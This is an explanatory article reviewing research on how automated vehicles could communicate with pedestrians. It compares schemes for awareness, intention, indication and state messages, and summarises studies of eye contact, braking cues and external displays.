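# What an automated vehicle should tell pedestrians: awareness, intention, indication and state, and how people rank them

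## What a pedestrian needs to know when no one is driving

An automated vehicle performs the whole driving task, at least under some conditions, with no human steering or braking. When its path crosses a pedestrian's, one of them has to let the other go first, just as with an ordinary car. But with an ordinary car, the pedestrian can sometimes catch the driver's eye or get a wave. Since the mid-2010s, researchers in traffic psychology and vehicle design have studied how much pedestrians rely on the driver and what an automated vehicle should show them instead. In *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles*, Tran, Dey and Tomitsch (2026) gathered 620 publications on the subject, which study pedestrians far more than any other road users.

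Researchers distinguish implicit from explicit communication on the road. Implicit communication is what a vehicle's motion shows, including its speed, its distance and whether it is braking. Explicit communication is a signal that someone gives to inform others, such as a wave, a flash of the headlamps or a turn signal.

### How people decide to cross

Pedestrians decide whether to cross mostly by how soon the car will reach them. This time to arrival is the car's distance divided by its speed, so a car 30 m away moving at 10 m/s will arrive in 3 seconds. Rasouli and Tsotsos (2018) report in *Joint Attention in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction* that people usually wait when the time is under 3 seconds and very likely cross when it is over 7.

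Pedestrians can judge how soon an approaching car will reach them by sight, without calculating it. The car's image grows as it approaches, and the ratio between the image's size and its rate of growth gives the time left before contact. *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes this relation. How the ratio changes from moment to moment also shows whether the car is braking hard enough to avoid a collision.

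Pedestrians judge an approaching car by more than its time to arrival. When two cars are both 4 seconds away, people are more willing to cross in front of the faster one, because it is further off, so its image grows more slowly and it looks less threatening. Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024), in *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making*, argue that this may be a reasonable adaptation to noisy eyesight and not a mistake. It also happens outside the laboratory. *Dynamics of Pedestrian Crossing Decisions Based on Vehicle Trajectories* (2019) found that pedestrians in Boston gave themselves less time when vehicles were faster.

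A braking car is harder for pedestrians to judge. *How Do We Study Pedestrian Interaction with Automated Vehicles?* (Merat, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes a virtual-reality experiment in which people crossed between two cars, the second of which sometimes slowed down. In those trials, 51% of the crossings came before the second car began to brake, 18% while it was braking and 31% after it had stopped. Most people either crossed early or waited until they were nearly certain.

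Pedestrians who cross while a car is still braking seem to respond to the braking itself. In *Variable-Drift Diffusion Models of Pedestrian Road-Crossing Decisions*, Pekkanen, Giles and colleagues (2021) put 20 people in a virtual-reality headset at a zebra crossing and had them press a button when they felt safe to cross. Participants crossed earlier when the car braked harder, stopping 8 m short of them instead of 4 m. Harder braking also lengthens the time to arrival, so the team fitted a model that separates the two cues and found that braking had its own effect. Low speed also seems to matter in itself. Wang and colleagues analysed the same 20 people and found that, when the car appeared only 2.3 seconds away, participants crossed earlier in front of a yielding car that had started at 25 km/h than one that had started at 50 km/h. The sample is small, though the main patterns also appear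 in other experiments. Tzigieras (2025) notes that it remains unclear how people use such cues to form a belief about what the car will do.

Drivers' signals play only a small part in how pedestrians and vehicles interact. Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2020), in *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*, watched 701 encounters between pedestrians and vehicles at six places in Leeds, Athens and Munich. Fewer than 1% of the vehicles honked or flashed their lights, and about 4% of the drivers and about 6% of the pedestrians made a hand gesture. About half of the pedestrians questioned straight after crossing in Leeds and Athens said they had used no information from the driver. Dey and Terken (2017), in *Pedestrian interaction with vehicles*, coded video of busy traffic and called explicit communication "rare to non-existent".

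Some researchers dispute this. Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2017), in *Agreeing to Cross*, saw nods or hand gestures in 15% of cases, and they hold that more than 90% of pedestrians communicate their intention to cross, mostly by looking towards the traffic. Lee and colleagues saw much the same behaviour, with 89% of pedestrians looking towards the approaching vehicle, but interpreted it differently. A pedestrian who looks at a car may be signalling to the driver or just checking how fast the car is coming. Rasouli and Tsotsos (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles that Interact with Pedestrians*, favour the eye-contact interpretation, and object that researchers who reported almost no explicit communication had no accurate way to track anyone's gaze. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to claims that eye contact took place. Lee's team dropped "clearly made eye contact" from its checklist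 after a pilot because observers could not establish it with certainty.

The setting probably explains some of the disagreement. Lee's team studied roads with a 50 km/h limit, and expects more gestures on slower roads, at short distances, and in deadlocks where each side waits for the other. In *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions*, Lee and Domeyer describe a similar pattern in recent work, where encounters begin with motion and explicit cues become more frequent as the two parties get closer. So pedestrians read the motion first and look to the driver when they are still unsure.

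### What goes with the driver

A car without a driver still slows down, stops and shows its turn signals, but pedestrians lose the driver's nods, hand gestures, facial expressions and eye contact. A driver's gaze reassures pedestrians because they take it as a sign that the driver has detected them, as Schieben, Wilbrink and colleagues (2019) point out in *Designing the interaction of automated vehicles with other traffic participants*. In complex situations, pedestrians also use gestures to settle who goes first.

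Pedestrians may lose less than they think when there is no driver to make eye contact with. In *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers*, AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues (2019) showed people photographs of a car at distances from 5 to 30 m, in nine kinds of light. When one group was asked whether there was a driver, about 60% of the answers were "I can't see" at 10 m, and about 90% at 25 m. When the other group was asked where the driver was looking, 60% of the answers were "I can't see" even at 5 m, and 91% at 15 m. Yet 66% of the same participants had said they try to make eye contact when they cross. The researchers suggest that people decide from the car's motion and afterwards attribute the decision to eye contact. The exact distances should be treated with some caution, because a photograph on a computer screen is a poor substitute for a car in the street, but the gap between what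 people report and what they can see is large.

Experiments without a visible driver give different results depending on whether researchers observed what pedestrians did or asked them about it. In a virtual-reality study that Merat and colleagues summarise, people crossed in the same way whether the driver was attentive, distracted or absent, but their answers about risk and control differed between these conditions. AlAdawy and colleagues review two older field studies. In one, most pedestrians managed to cross in front of a seemingly driverless car using only cues from the vehicle. In the other, many said they would not cross because nothing confirmed that anyone had seen them.

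Schieben and colleagues warn that when someone sits behind the wheel while the system drives, pedestrians may read that person's glances and gestures as they would a driver's, even though the person is not controlling the car.

The usual proposal for filling the gap is an external human-machine interface (eHMI), which is any light, display, projection or sound on the outside of a vehicle meant to inform people around it. Tran and colleagues count 163 publications on lights, such as light bands and marker lamps, 153 on displays, 47 on human-like features such as eyes, 44 on sounds and 37 on projections. *External Human–Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicle-to-Pedestrian Communication* (Rouchitsas and Alm, 2019) describes prototypes of most of these. Renault put a light strip on the front of a car, Drive.ai mounted panels with the words "Waiting for you to cross", and Mitsubishi projected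 the car's intended path onto the road. Jaguar Land Rover turned the headlights into a pair of eyes, and Semcon built a front display that smiles when the car is about to yield. Far fewer eHMIs have reached public roads. The robotaxi company Waymo has trialled a display in a dome on the roof, and Mercedes-Benz has approval for turquoise marker lamps that show a car is driving itself.

### One encounter, second by second

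Suppose a woman is standing at the kerb, waiting to cross a single lane at an unmarked crossing with no signal. An automated car approaches at 36 km/h (10 m/s). When it is 20 m from the crossing, it begins to brake at a steady 2.5 m/s², and it stops at the crossing's edge 4 seconds later.

| Seconds since braking began | Speed | Distance to the crossing | Time to arrival at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
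| 0 | 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 20 m | 2.0 s |
| 1 | 7.5 m/s (27 km/h) | 11.25 m | 1.5 s |
| 2 | 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 5 m | 1.0 s |
| 3 | 2.5 m/s (9 km/h) | 1.25 m | 0.5 s |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | none: the car has stopped |

The last column, time to arrival, keeps falling even when the car is braking to a stop. A car with speed *v* and steady braking *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. If it is going to stop exactly at the crossing, that is also its distance from the crossing, and dividing by *v* gives a time to arrival of *v*/2*a*. This falls by half a second every second, compared with a full second for a car that keeps its speed. A pedestrian who went by time to arrival alone would think the danger was growing until the car stopped.

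If the car had begun braking 4 m earlier and stopped 4 m short, the time to arrival would have fallen from 2.4 seconds to 1.8, then risen to 2.1 by the third second. Pedestrians appear to take such a rise as a signal that it is safe to cross, according to *Dynamics of Pedestrian Crossing Decisions Based on Vehicle Trajectories*. This may partly explain why stopping early works so well as a courtesy.

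At the start, the woman can judge only by the car's speed and distance. The car is 2 seconds away, and she would need 2.7 seconds to cross a 3.5 m lane at 1.31 m/s, the walking pace in Pekkanen's experiment, so she is right to wait. The car has barely begun to brake, and she cannot see its brake lights because they are at the back. Even if there were a driver, she probably could not make out their face at 20 m.

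*After one second* the car is 11.25 m away. Without braking it would be 10 m away, so it is hard to tell from its position that it is braking. The growth of its image is a better clue, at about three-fifths the rate for a car that had kept its speed. Even if the pedestrian notices this, she still does not know why the car is slowing. At the Leeds junction that Lee and colleagues watched, 58% of the vehicles slowed for other traffic and 30% for the pedestrian they were observing.

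*After two seconds* the car has covered three-quarters of its stopping distance but lost only half of its speed. At about this point, people in the virtual-reality trials began to respond to a yielding car that had appeared 2.3 seconds away. A pedestrian who misjudges the car now has little time to correct the mistake, because if it stopped braking it would reach the crossing in one second. At 5 m a pedestrian has some chance of seeing where a driver is looking, but in this car the driver's seat is empty or occupied by a passenger with a phone.

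*After three seconds* the car is little more than a metre from the crossing, moving at the speed of a slow jog. The pedestrian can be fairly sure that it is stopping, but not that it is stopping for her.

After four seconds the car is standing still, and the pedestrian can learn nothing more from its motion. A human driver could wave her across, but no one is driving this car. It may have detected her and be waiting for her to cross. It may equally have stopped for something further up the road, and could then pull away as soon as the road clears, perhaps while she is in front of it.

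Researchers dispute whether a pedestrian needs any information beyond the vehicle's motion. If she does, it will be one of four kinds. An awareness message would show that the vehicle has detected someone, or her in particular. An intention message would show whether it is about to yield, keep going or start moving. Indication means the conventional signals for turning and stopping, such as turn signals and stop lamps. A state message would show how the vehicle is operating, above all whether it is driving itself.

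Pedestrians can't take in four messages in four seconds while watching a car approach. According to Lee and Domeyer's summary, guidance from the International Organization for Standardization recommends using as few messages as possible, three at most, and leaves open whether vehicles need an eHMI at all. Pedestrians can say what they would like to see, but two-thirds of AlAdawy's participants said they look for eye contact, which they could not have found at most distances. Experimenters can measure which messages help people cross safely, and regulators decide what a car may display. These three groups may favour different messages, so if a vehicle can show only one or two, it is unclear which they should be and who should decide.

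## Four types of information and the lines between them

The list of awareness, intention, indication and state comes from a survey at Uppsala University in Sweden. In *Crowdsourcing eHMI Designs*, Cumbal, Gürdür Broo and Castellano (2025) asked people across Europe to rank the four. Respondents ranked awareness and intention almost equally, ahead of indication and state. The meaning of that ranking depends on how respondents understood the four terms, which the researchers published without definitions.

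### What each type means

The types are easiest to tell apart by asking what would make a message false.

An awareness message is false if the car's sensors and software have not detected anyone. One of the people interviewed by Schieben and colleagues suggested the wording "Person detected". AutonoMI, a design described in *Autonomous Vehicles that Interact with Pedestrians*, uses a strip of lights instead. The lights nearest the pedestrian come on when the car recognises them, and follow them as they cross. On a busy pavement, these lights can show which pedestrian the car has detected, whereas "Person detected" could refer to anyone.

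An intention message is harder to check because it concerns the future. A car has an intention only in the sense that its software is following a plan, so a message can be correct when it appears and turn out wrong because the plan changes. *Survey on eHMI concepts* (Bazilinskyy, Dodou and de Winter, 2019) added the intention message "Will stop" to a photograph of a car to see whether people would feel safe crossing. Another intention message is a pattern of lights that means the car is about to start moving.

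Indication consists of conventional signals that every road user already knows, such as a flashing turn signal or a red stop lamp. These signals are grouped by their form. A turn signal is about the near future and a stop lamp is about the present, so no single test can show whether an indication is false.

A state message is false if the vehicle is not operating in the way shown. The standard example is the turquoise marker lamp, which is false if a human is driving. *Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces* (2026), a checklist for scoring designs, includes another state message, a signal that the vehicle cannot move.

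The four types do not include advice, such as a "Walk" message. Advice tells the pedestrian what to do, so it can be good or bad but not true or false.

### Where the list comes from

The Uppsala participants learned about the four types together with seven ways of presenting them, including lights, text and speech. Cumbal and colleagues write that they drew "these components" from two earlier works. They use "components" to mean the lights, text and speech, so they are probably not crediting those works with the four types. Neither work contains the list of four types.

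One of the two is *Autonomous Vehicles that Interact with Pedestrians*, which divides displays into only two groups. Informative displays give the car's speed or intention, and advisory displays suggest whether to cross. Some of its examples also convey information that neither group covers. Besides AutonoMI, it describes an array of lights above the windscreen in which the middle lights mean the car is driving itself, and other patterns mean it is yielding or about to move. The survey often applies the words "awareness" and "intention" to the pedestrian, meaning whether the pedestrian has looked towards the car and whether they are about to cross.

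The other work is the survey by Bazilinskyy and colleagues, who sort messages by point of view. Egocentric messages refer to the pedestrian ("Walk") and allocentric ones to the vehicle ("Braking"). Of the 22 industry designs they collected, 11 were egocentric, 6 were allocentric, 4 were both, and they could not classify one. They also divide allocentric messages into those about the car's current state, such as "Braking", and those about its target state, such as "Stopping". Neither work comes closer than this to distinguishing state from intention. Their collection includes a Toyota design with the words "Turning left" and an arrow on the bumper, but they have no category for indications.

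The fourfold list seems to be the Uppsala team's own. Its first two names were already common, and the team cites a 2018 study by Mahadevan and colleagues that has both "awareness" and "intent" in its title. "Indications" is more ambiguous. English speakers would naturally take it to mean turn signals and the like, which British drivers call indicators. But Spain and Portugal were among the four countries that supplied more than half of the participants, and in Spanish *indicaciones* usually means directions or instructions. A participant who read it that way would have been ranking advice. Everyone in the survey had to be proficient in English, and pictures illustrated each option, so the misreading may have been rare, but the published text doesn't give enough information to tell.

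### A scheme built from ordinary traffic

Schieben and colleagues arrived at a different set of four, starting from research on how people interact in traffic today. An earlier review had named five influences on that interaction: traffic rules, expectations, individual differences, the way people adapt their behaviour, and informal rules together with non-verbal communication. A vehicle designer can do little about the law or differences between people, so the team concentrated on expectations and on informal and non-verbal communication. They then asked what information people use to predict a vehicle's behaviour and coordinate with it, and what would have to replace that information when no one is driving.

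People expect a truck to move more slowly than a sports car and a collision with it to be worse. The team derived the category *driving mode* from such expectations. It covers anything that helps others form the right expectations of the vehicle, such as whether it is driving itself. People also predict what a car will do from its speed, path and signals, which led to the category *next manoeuvres*. They take slowing down, eye contact or a turn of the driver's head as evidence that the driver has seen them, which led to *perception of the environment*. When two road users want the same piece of road, they use gestures and headlamp flashes to settle who goes first. This led to *cooperation capabilities*, which includes advice such as telling a pedestrian to cross.

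The derivation is stronger for some categories than for others. Pedestrians already look for information about a vehicle's manoeuvres and perception. Driving mode rests on an analogy with vehicle type, which people can see, but in ordinary traffic they have never needed to ask whether a car has a driver. For cooperation, Schieben and colleagues knew of only one study of an advisory display on an automated vehicle, and it found no effect on crossing. They offer the scheme as a guide for designers and do not treat all four categories as requirements.

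They also used it to sort what people told them about automated vehicles, and some remarks did not fit neatly. One person, asked about crossing where there were no traffic lights, wanted to know "If [the AV] detected me, and will stop or decelerate". The team filed this under manoeuvres, though the first half is about perception. They split warnings between two categories, putting a sound to alert pedestrians in the vehicle's path under perception and a horn blast at someone who had run across the road under cooperation.

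Later writers changed the labels. In *External Human–Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles from Pedestrians’ Perspective*, Guo, Yuan and colleagues (2022) list driving status, intention, perceptions and cooperation capabilities. In *A qualitative focus groups study to identify how pedestrians perceive the arrival*, Schwartz and Gronier (2025) list awareness, intention, status and cooperation capabilities. They define awareness as the people and objects that the vehicle has detected, and intention as what it is about to do, such as yielding or not. Status is its current mode, automated or manual, and cooperation means asking others to do something, such as stop or pass. Three of these names nearly match the Uppsala list, which has indications instead of cooperation.

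### What seventy designs convey

A third way to find categories is to look at what designers have proposed. In *Taming the eHMI jungle*, Dey, Habibovic and colleagues (2020) classified 70 designs from research papers, patents and car companies, all from before June 2019. They used 18 features, such as colour, position and number of messages. Two of the features concern content.

Among the vehicle states that a design can cover, the team separates driving mode, meaning whether the automation is on, from driving action, such as cruising or yielding. They do so because a car may stop when there is nobody to yield to, and a lamp for automated mode would still stay lit. Of the 70 designs, 45 convey that the car is yielding, and 16 have a separate signal for automated mode.

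The other feature is the message a design uses when it is unclear who should go first, and it has eight categories:

- *Intention* is what the vehicle is doing or about to do as a matter of plan, such as driving on, yielding or setting off.
- *Current functional action* is what the vehicle is physically doing, such as "engaging brakes", with nothing about what comes next.
- *Situational awareness* is what the vehicle has detected around it.
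- *Advice* covers instructions, and also messages that make the car's action depend on the other person's.
- *Path* is the vehicle's intended route or stopping point.
- *Time-to-cross* is a countdown of how long the pedestrian has left.
- *Danger or safety zone* is a marked area around the vehicle.
- *Warning* is any general warning that fits nowhere else.

Intention is the most common type, appearing in 39 of the 70 designs, 17 of which convey nothing else. Only 2 designs report a current action. Different types of message can also convey the same fact. Since 45 designs convey yielding but only 39 have an intention message, at least six must convey yielding in some other way, such as "please cross".

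The categories seem workable, though the evidence is thin. Two team members classified all 70 designs together, then two others independently classified three of the designs and agreed on everything.

The table sets the three schemes side by side.

| Cumbal and colleagues | Schieben and colleagues | Dey and colleagues | How well they match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Perception of the environment | Situational awareness | Good match, though Dey's category includes objects as well as people |
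| Intention | Next manoeuvres | Intention; path | One type in two schemes, two in the third |
| Indication | Next manoeuvres | No category; a stop lamp would be a current functional action | Not a separate type in either of the other schemes |
| State | Driving mode | Driving mode, listed among vehicle states and not among messages | Good match if state means mode; poor if it includes motion |
| Missing | Cooperation capabilities | Advice | Absent from the 2025 list |
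| Missing | No single category | Time-to-cross; danger or safety zone; warning | Absent from the 2025 list |

The largest gap in the 2025 list is advice, which 29% of Dey's designs give. Participants who wanted the car to tell them when to cross would have had to choose the closest available option, probably intention. Whether vehicles should give advice is a separate dispute.

### Messages that fit more than one type

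A turn signal conveys intention, because it means that the car is going to turn. Schieben and colleagues treat it as information about the next manoeuvre, and Toyota's "Turning left" would convey the same fact in words. The turn signal is nevertheless called an indication because it is standard equipment and people already know it. The 2026 checklist has an item for designs that show which way the vehicle is turning, with a note that this "does not replace blinkers", so the same information can appear twice.

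This makes it odd to rank intention above indication. People may have meant that a new display is worth more than a familiar lamp. Or they may have thought of intention as yielding and indication as turning, which would make sense for someone waiting to cross in front of a car going straight on. Either reading would produce the same ranking.

A stop lamp shows that the car is braking now, but people tend to take it as a sign that the car will stop. They are usually right, but a car can also brake and then keep going. The car in the earlier example braked steadily to a halt at the crossing's edge. Suppose another car brakes in exactly the same way for 2 seconds, down to 5 m/s, and then holds that speed. After those 2 seconds both cars are 5 m from the crossing, but the second car drives onto it a second later.

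For those 2 seconds, nobody could tell the cars apart by their motion. A lamp that showed braking would be lit on both, but the word "Stopping" would be true of only one. Bazilinskyy and colleagues are therefore right to distinguish current state from target state, and the two differ most while a pedestrian is deciding whether to step out.

"Slowing down" can be read as either a state or an intention. Taken literally, it describes what the vehicle is doing now. Dey and colleagues list it as a vehicle state, alongside yielding and resting, and seven of their designs show it. But few people would bother to read a sign that only confirmed a change in speed, and a pedestrian who sees "slowing down" will probably conclude that the car is going to stop. Deaf and hard-of-hearing participants in *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface* (2026) asked for a clear change in the display between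 slowing down and fully stopped, so that pedestrians could see both "the intention and state" of the vehicle. The designers gave each stage its own display, but the one for slowing down still has to show both what the vehicle is doing and what it will do next.

English grammar makes this worse, because "stopping" can mean that the car is already stopping or that it is about to, as in "we're stopping at the next services". A display with room for one word cannot easily show which is meant, but a two-word display could use "will stop" for the second meaning.

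Speed is another borderline item, with three defensible classifications. A display of the car's current speed describes the present, so it would count as state. Schieben and colleagues discuss one under next manoeuvres, because pedestrians use speed to work out what the car will do. Dey and colleagues put an always-on speed display under "cruising".

### Being seen and being given way to

Awareness and intention are separate types of information, because a vehicle may or may not yield to a pedestrian, whether or not it has detected them. People often treat the two as one. Schieben and colleagues point out that when a vehicle slows at a zebra crossing, others may assume that it has detected them and will stop for that reason.

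| | The car yields | The car does not yield |
|---|---|---|
| **It has detected her** | It stops for her and waits until she has crossed. | It has the right of way, or is too close to stop comfortably, and drives on. |
| **It has not detected her** | It stops for another pedestrian and may set off again while she is in the road. | It drives on without reacting to her. |

The situation in the top right cell can arise even when the car is working properly. Suppose the woman reaches the kerb when the car is 10 m away and moving at 10 m/s. To stop in time, it would have to brake at 5 m/s², twice as hard as in the example. If she is standing still and the car has the right of way, it may reasonably keep going while tracking her. The message "Person detected" would be true, but dangerous if she took it as a promise to stop.

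Dey and colleagues classify a design as "not yielding" if it shows that the car has recognised someone but will not yield. If it shows only that the car is driving along, they classify it as "cruising", even though a cruising car is not yielding either. Their "not yielding" category therefore includes an awareness message. *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (2025) reports an interface that helped pedestrians recognise sooner that an automated vehicle was not going to yield. A horn does something similar in ordinary traffic, since a driver who sounds it at a pedestrian has clearly noticed them and is not inviting them to cross.

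In the bottom left cell, the car is yielding to someone other than her, perhaps a child crossing from the other side or a cyclist who has stopped in the road. A car that has stopped for a queue ahead looks the same from the kerb, but it isn't yielding, because yielding means slowing or stopping so that a pedestrian can go first. "Stopping" would be a true message in each of these situations, but none of them gives her reason to think the car will stay where it is.

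Awareness and intention are not fully independent. A car can detect a pedestrian without yielding to her, but it must detect her in order to yield to her. "Stopping for you" therefore conveys both that the car plans to stop and that it has detected her, while "Stopping" conveys only the plan.

Intention and awareness also differ in their negative messages. A car can display "Won't stop", but it cannot address "I have not seen you" to a particular pedestrian, because it would have to detect her first. At best, it can leave the awareness display in a default position that people have learned to read as "no one detected". Without such a default, a blank display could mean that the car has missed her or that it has no awareness display.

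Experimenters can present awareness and intention at different times. In the video simulations for *A Collaborative Crowdsourcing Method for Designing External Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles* (Cumbal, Göransson and colleagues, 2026), an approaching bus signalled that it had detected the pedestrian at one point on the road, signalled that it intended to yield at another, and gave further help with crossing at a third. Measuring the messages separately is harder. The team wanted to know which design best conveyed the bus's awareness of pedestrians, and had participants press a key when they felt safe to cross. Someone who presses the key early may have understood that the bus had detected them, that it was stopping, or both, and the key press doesn't show which. The researchers acknowledge that it also reflects perceived safety as well as comprehension.

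### Which lines are sharp

Awareness and intention are clearly distinct, since a car can have either one without the other. Driving mode is also clearly distinct from the other types of information. A marker lamp that shows the car is driving itself doesn't show whether it has detected anyone or is going to stop.

The line between present action and intention is clear in principle, as the two braking cars show, but in practice it depends on a verb ending. The line between intention and advice also depends on wording. Dey and colleagues note that a pedestrian may take a message about yielding as a request to cross, so they counted a message as advice only when it contained an obvious instruction or made the car's action depend on the pedestrian's. By that rule, "waiting for you" is advice. Bazilinskyy and colleagues classify Drive.ai's similar "Waiting for You to Cross" as both egocentric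 and allocentric. The phrase also implies that the car has detected someone, is standing still and plans to remain so, which means it touches on all four types of information.

Messages without words are even more open to interpretation. When Bazilinskyy and colleagues asked people what each of the industry designs meant, the word "sensor" appeared in 1,591 of about 41,000 answers, mostly for designs without text. These people mistook a light intended as a message for equipment that scans the road. They were a small share of the answers, but classifying messages by type cannot correct this mistake, because it is about whether the car is communicating at all.

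Indication and intention can have the same content, since a turn signal belongs to both. Indication concerns how a car should convey something, while the other three types concern what it should convey. People who rank all four together therefore have to compare a kind of lamp with kinds of information.

These differences affect how much we can conclude from the Uppsala rankings. Ranking awareness against intention fairly compares two distinct facts, provided participants did not assume that a car that had seen them would stop. State's low rank is harder to interpret because participants who took the word to mean automated mode were judging something different from those who took it to mean speed or braking. Full sentences such as "it has detected you", "it will stop for you", "its turn signal is on" and "it is driving itself" would be less ambiguous.

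## Awareness: telling pedestrians they have been detected

The case for awareness messages starts from what pedestrians get from a human driver:

1. When a driver makes eye contact with a pedestrian, she learns that the driver has seen her.
2. A car without a driver cannot make eye contact.
3. A car can yield to her only if it has detected her.
4. An automated car should therefore show her that it has detected her.

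Many people find this argument convincing. In a survey about the automated shuttles of the European CityMobil2 project, people most wanted to know whether the shuttle had detected them. But the argument depends on how much pedestrians learn from eye contact, and on what they conclude when they know that a car has detected them.

### What eye contact contributes

Lee and colleagues point out that road authorities in California, Arizona and Alberta advise pedestrians to make eye contact with drivers. The advice assumes that pedestrians can see the driver's eyes. Of the people AlAdawy and colleagues tested, 79% believed they could see a driver's eyes through a windscreen, but only 53% still believed it after looking at the study's photographs. Even when participants thought they could tell where the driver was looking, they were right only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

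It is unclear how often drivers and pedestrians make eye contact. In Lee's survey, 27% of pedestrians said that the driver had returned their gaze, but according to *Towards the detection of driver–pedestrian eye contact*, studies have assumed eye contact instead of measuring it.

People feel safer crossing when they can see a driver looking at them. In *The effect of drivers' eye contact on pedestrians' perceived safety*, Onkhar, Bazilinskyy and colleagues (2022) showed 1,835 people animated videos of a small car approaching at 13 km/h. Participants held down a key for as long as they felt safe to cross. Key presses rose from 31% without eye contact to 50% with it, though the car's motion had a stronger effect. The moments when the driver turned towards or away from the pedestrian had more effect than a steady gaze.

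Eye contact had a good chance of working in this experiment because the car was slow, the view was zoomed in, and the instructions mentioned that some drivers would make eye contact. Earlier experiments had often compared an attentive driver with one who was reading a newspaper, which also exaggerates the benefit of eye contact. Onkhar's and AlAdawy's results are compatible because a driver's gaze reassures pedestrians only when they can see it, and at most distances they can't.

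Pedestrians could see a bright display from much further away than they can see a driver's eyes. The display would then give them information they rarely get today, so its designers would have to show that this information is useful instead of just claiming to replace eye contact.

Eye contact also influences drivers, and an awareness message does not replace that effect. AlAdawy and colleagues cite a field experiment in which more drivers stopped for pedestrians who looked them in the eye than for those who looked above their heads. The Association for Psychological Science's *Safe Crossings* discusses this result alongside experiments from the 1970s, in which drivers stopped more than twice as often for hitchhikers who looked at them. An automated car would respond this way only if its engineers programmed it to react to a pedestrian's gaze.

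### Hearing "I will stop" in "I see you"

A car can detect a pedestrian and still drive on, so an awareness message is useful only if she does not take it as a promise to stop. Onkhar's participants found eye contact with the driver intuitive while the car was braking and counterintuitive when it drove off, which suggests they expected a driver who looked at them to let them cross.

Designers have often built the same assumption into their displays. *Comparing State-of-the-Art and Emerging Augmented Reality Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicle-to-Pedestrian Communication* (2021) describes "Eyes on a car", which puts digital eyes on the headlamps. The eyes stare at a pedestrian who wants to cross, which signals that the car will stop. Otherwise they look at the road. In *Peeking Ahead of the Field Study* (2026), eyes turned towards the pedestrian mean both that the vehicle has noticed them and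 that it is safe to cross. With either design, a car that had detected someone but was not going to stop would have to turn its eyes away from them.

Researchers at the University of Tokyo tested robotic eyes in 2022. According to IoT World Today (2022), men often crossed when the vehicle was not going to stop, women often waited when it was, and the eyes reduced both mistakes. The eyes communicate the car's intent, according to the article, so the experiment is evidence for an intention message given through gaze. It also did not test automatic detection, since a person controlled the eyes.

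### Eyes, lights, icons and figures

People disagree about eye-like displays, the most literal substitute for eye contact. Onkhar and colleagues summarise a virtual-reality study with 15 participants, who made correct decisions faster and felt safer when a car's artificial eyes looked at them. In another study they cite, participants trusted virtual eyes the least of five designs. Some participants in "Eyes on a car" found the eyes artificial and not reliable enough.

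An automated vehicle can also display a virtual human driver. In a test that Onkhar and colleagues mention, 25 of 26 participants preferred a virtual driver who looked at them to a motionless one or none. However, a virtual driver may also lead people to expect abilities that the car does not have, such as understanding a wave.

Tracking lights such as AutonoMI's signal awareness without human-like features. Nissan's IDS concept car has light strips on both sides that show its awareness of pedestrians, and a separate text display for its intention. Separating the two messages at least lets the car show that it has detected someone without indicating that it will stop.

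Icons can also show what kind of road user a vehicle has detected. *Understanding the Headless Rider* (2021) reports a test of an automated shuttle bus on a public road in Vienna. A screen behind the windscreen showed a pictogram of a pedestrian, a cyclist or a car, depending on what the cameras had detected. Thirty people walked a 500 m route in both directions and crossed the road several times, with the screen on in one direction and off in the other. Half of them saw only the pictograms, and the other half also saw the words "bus brakes" or "bus starts".

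The questionnaires showed no significant difference between having the screen on and off. In interviews, 6 of the 15 people who saw only pictograms said the screen helped them understand or predict the shuttle, compared with 10 of the 15 who also saw the text. Three people in the first group and 10 in the second said it had influenced their behaviour. Some liked being noticed, and one compared the screen to looking a bus driver in the face. But two participants felt less safe because the screen showed a pedestrian or "bus brakes" while the shuttle seemed to keep its speed or accelerate. Displays of what a vehicle perceives have also added little in other experiments.

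### What people designed for themselves

Mahadevan, Somanath and Sharlin (2018), in *Communicating Awareness and Intent in Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction*, asked 12 people to invent displays that communicated both awareness and intention. Participants had half an hour to make their designs by arranging labels such as "LED", "speaker" and "laser projection" on a drawing of a crossing. The team discarded two participants' data and analysed 34 designs from the other 10, all of whom had experience designing user interfaces.

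All 34 designs communicated intention, but only 22 also communicated awareness, even though the instructions asked for both. Some participants may have thought that communicating awareness was unnecessary once the car had shown that it would stop.

The team then built four prototypes, each with at least one cue for awareness and one for intention:

- A light strip on the vehicle blinked blue for awareness and used other colours for intention, while a speaker announced "about to stop" or "about to start".
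- A speaker on the vehicle played "I can see you" and "you can cross now", and lights beside the road showed when it was safe to cross.
- An animated face on the vehicle followed the pedestrian with its eyes, and the pedestrian's phone vibrated when it was safe to cross.
- The pedestrian's phone played "I can see you", a printed hand on the vehicle waved, and lights beside the road showed when it was safe to cross.

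Ten people tried the prototypes with a remote-controlled Segway moving at 5 km/h in a corridor, and another ten tried them with a car moving at 10 km/h in a closed part of a car park. A researcher drove the car, but participants believed the people on board were only collecting data. For safety, participants in the car study did not cross but signalled when they would have.

Participants rated every prototype above the vehicle's motion alone. They all considered both awareness and intention important, but 6 of 10 in the Segway study and 7 of 10 in the car study put intention above awareness. That combined 13 of 20 is only weak evidence for a general preference, since 20 coin tosses give 13 or more heads about one time in eight. One participant gave a more persuasive reason for putting intention first, saying that once you know a driver has seen you, you expect the car to slow down, "but you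 never know".

The animated face was the worst cue in both studies. One participant objected, "I don't know if you see me or someone next to me". In the Segway study, 6 of 10 people chose the light strip as the best awareness cue. In the car study, 6 of 10 liked hearing that the vehicle had seen them.

When the vehicle had no display, 9 out of 10 participants based their confidence in its awareness and intention on its speed and stopping distance. A car that slows early and stops well short can therefore signal to pedestrians that it has detected them, even when they can't make eye contact with a driver. The study cannot show how much an awareness message adds to this, because every prototype also communicated intention and participants had a sheet explaining the signals.

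### Two pedestrians and one detection

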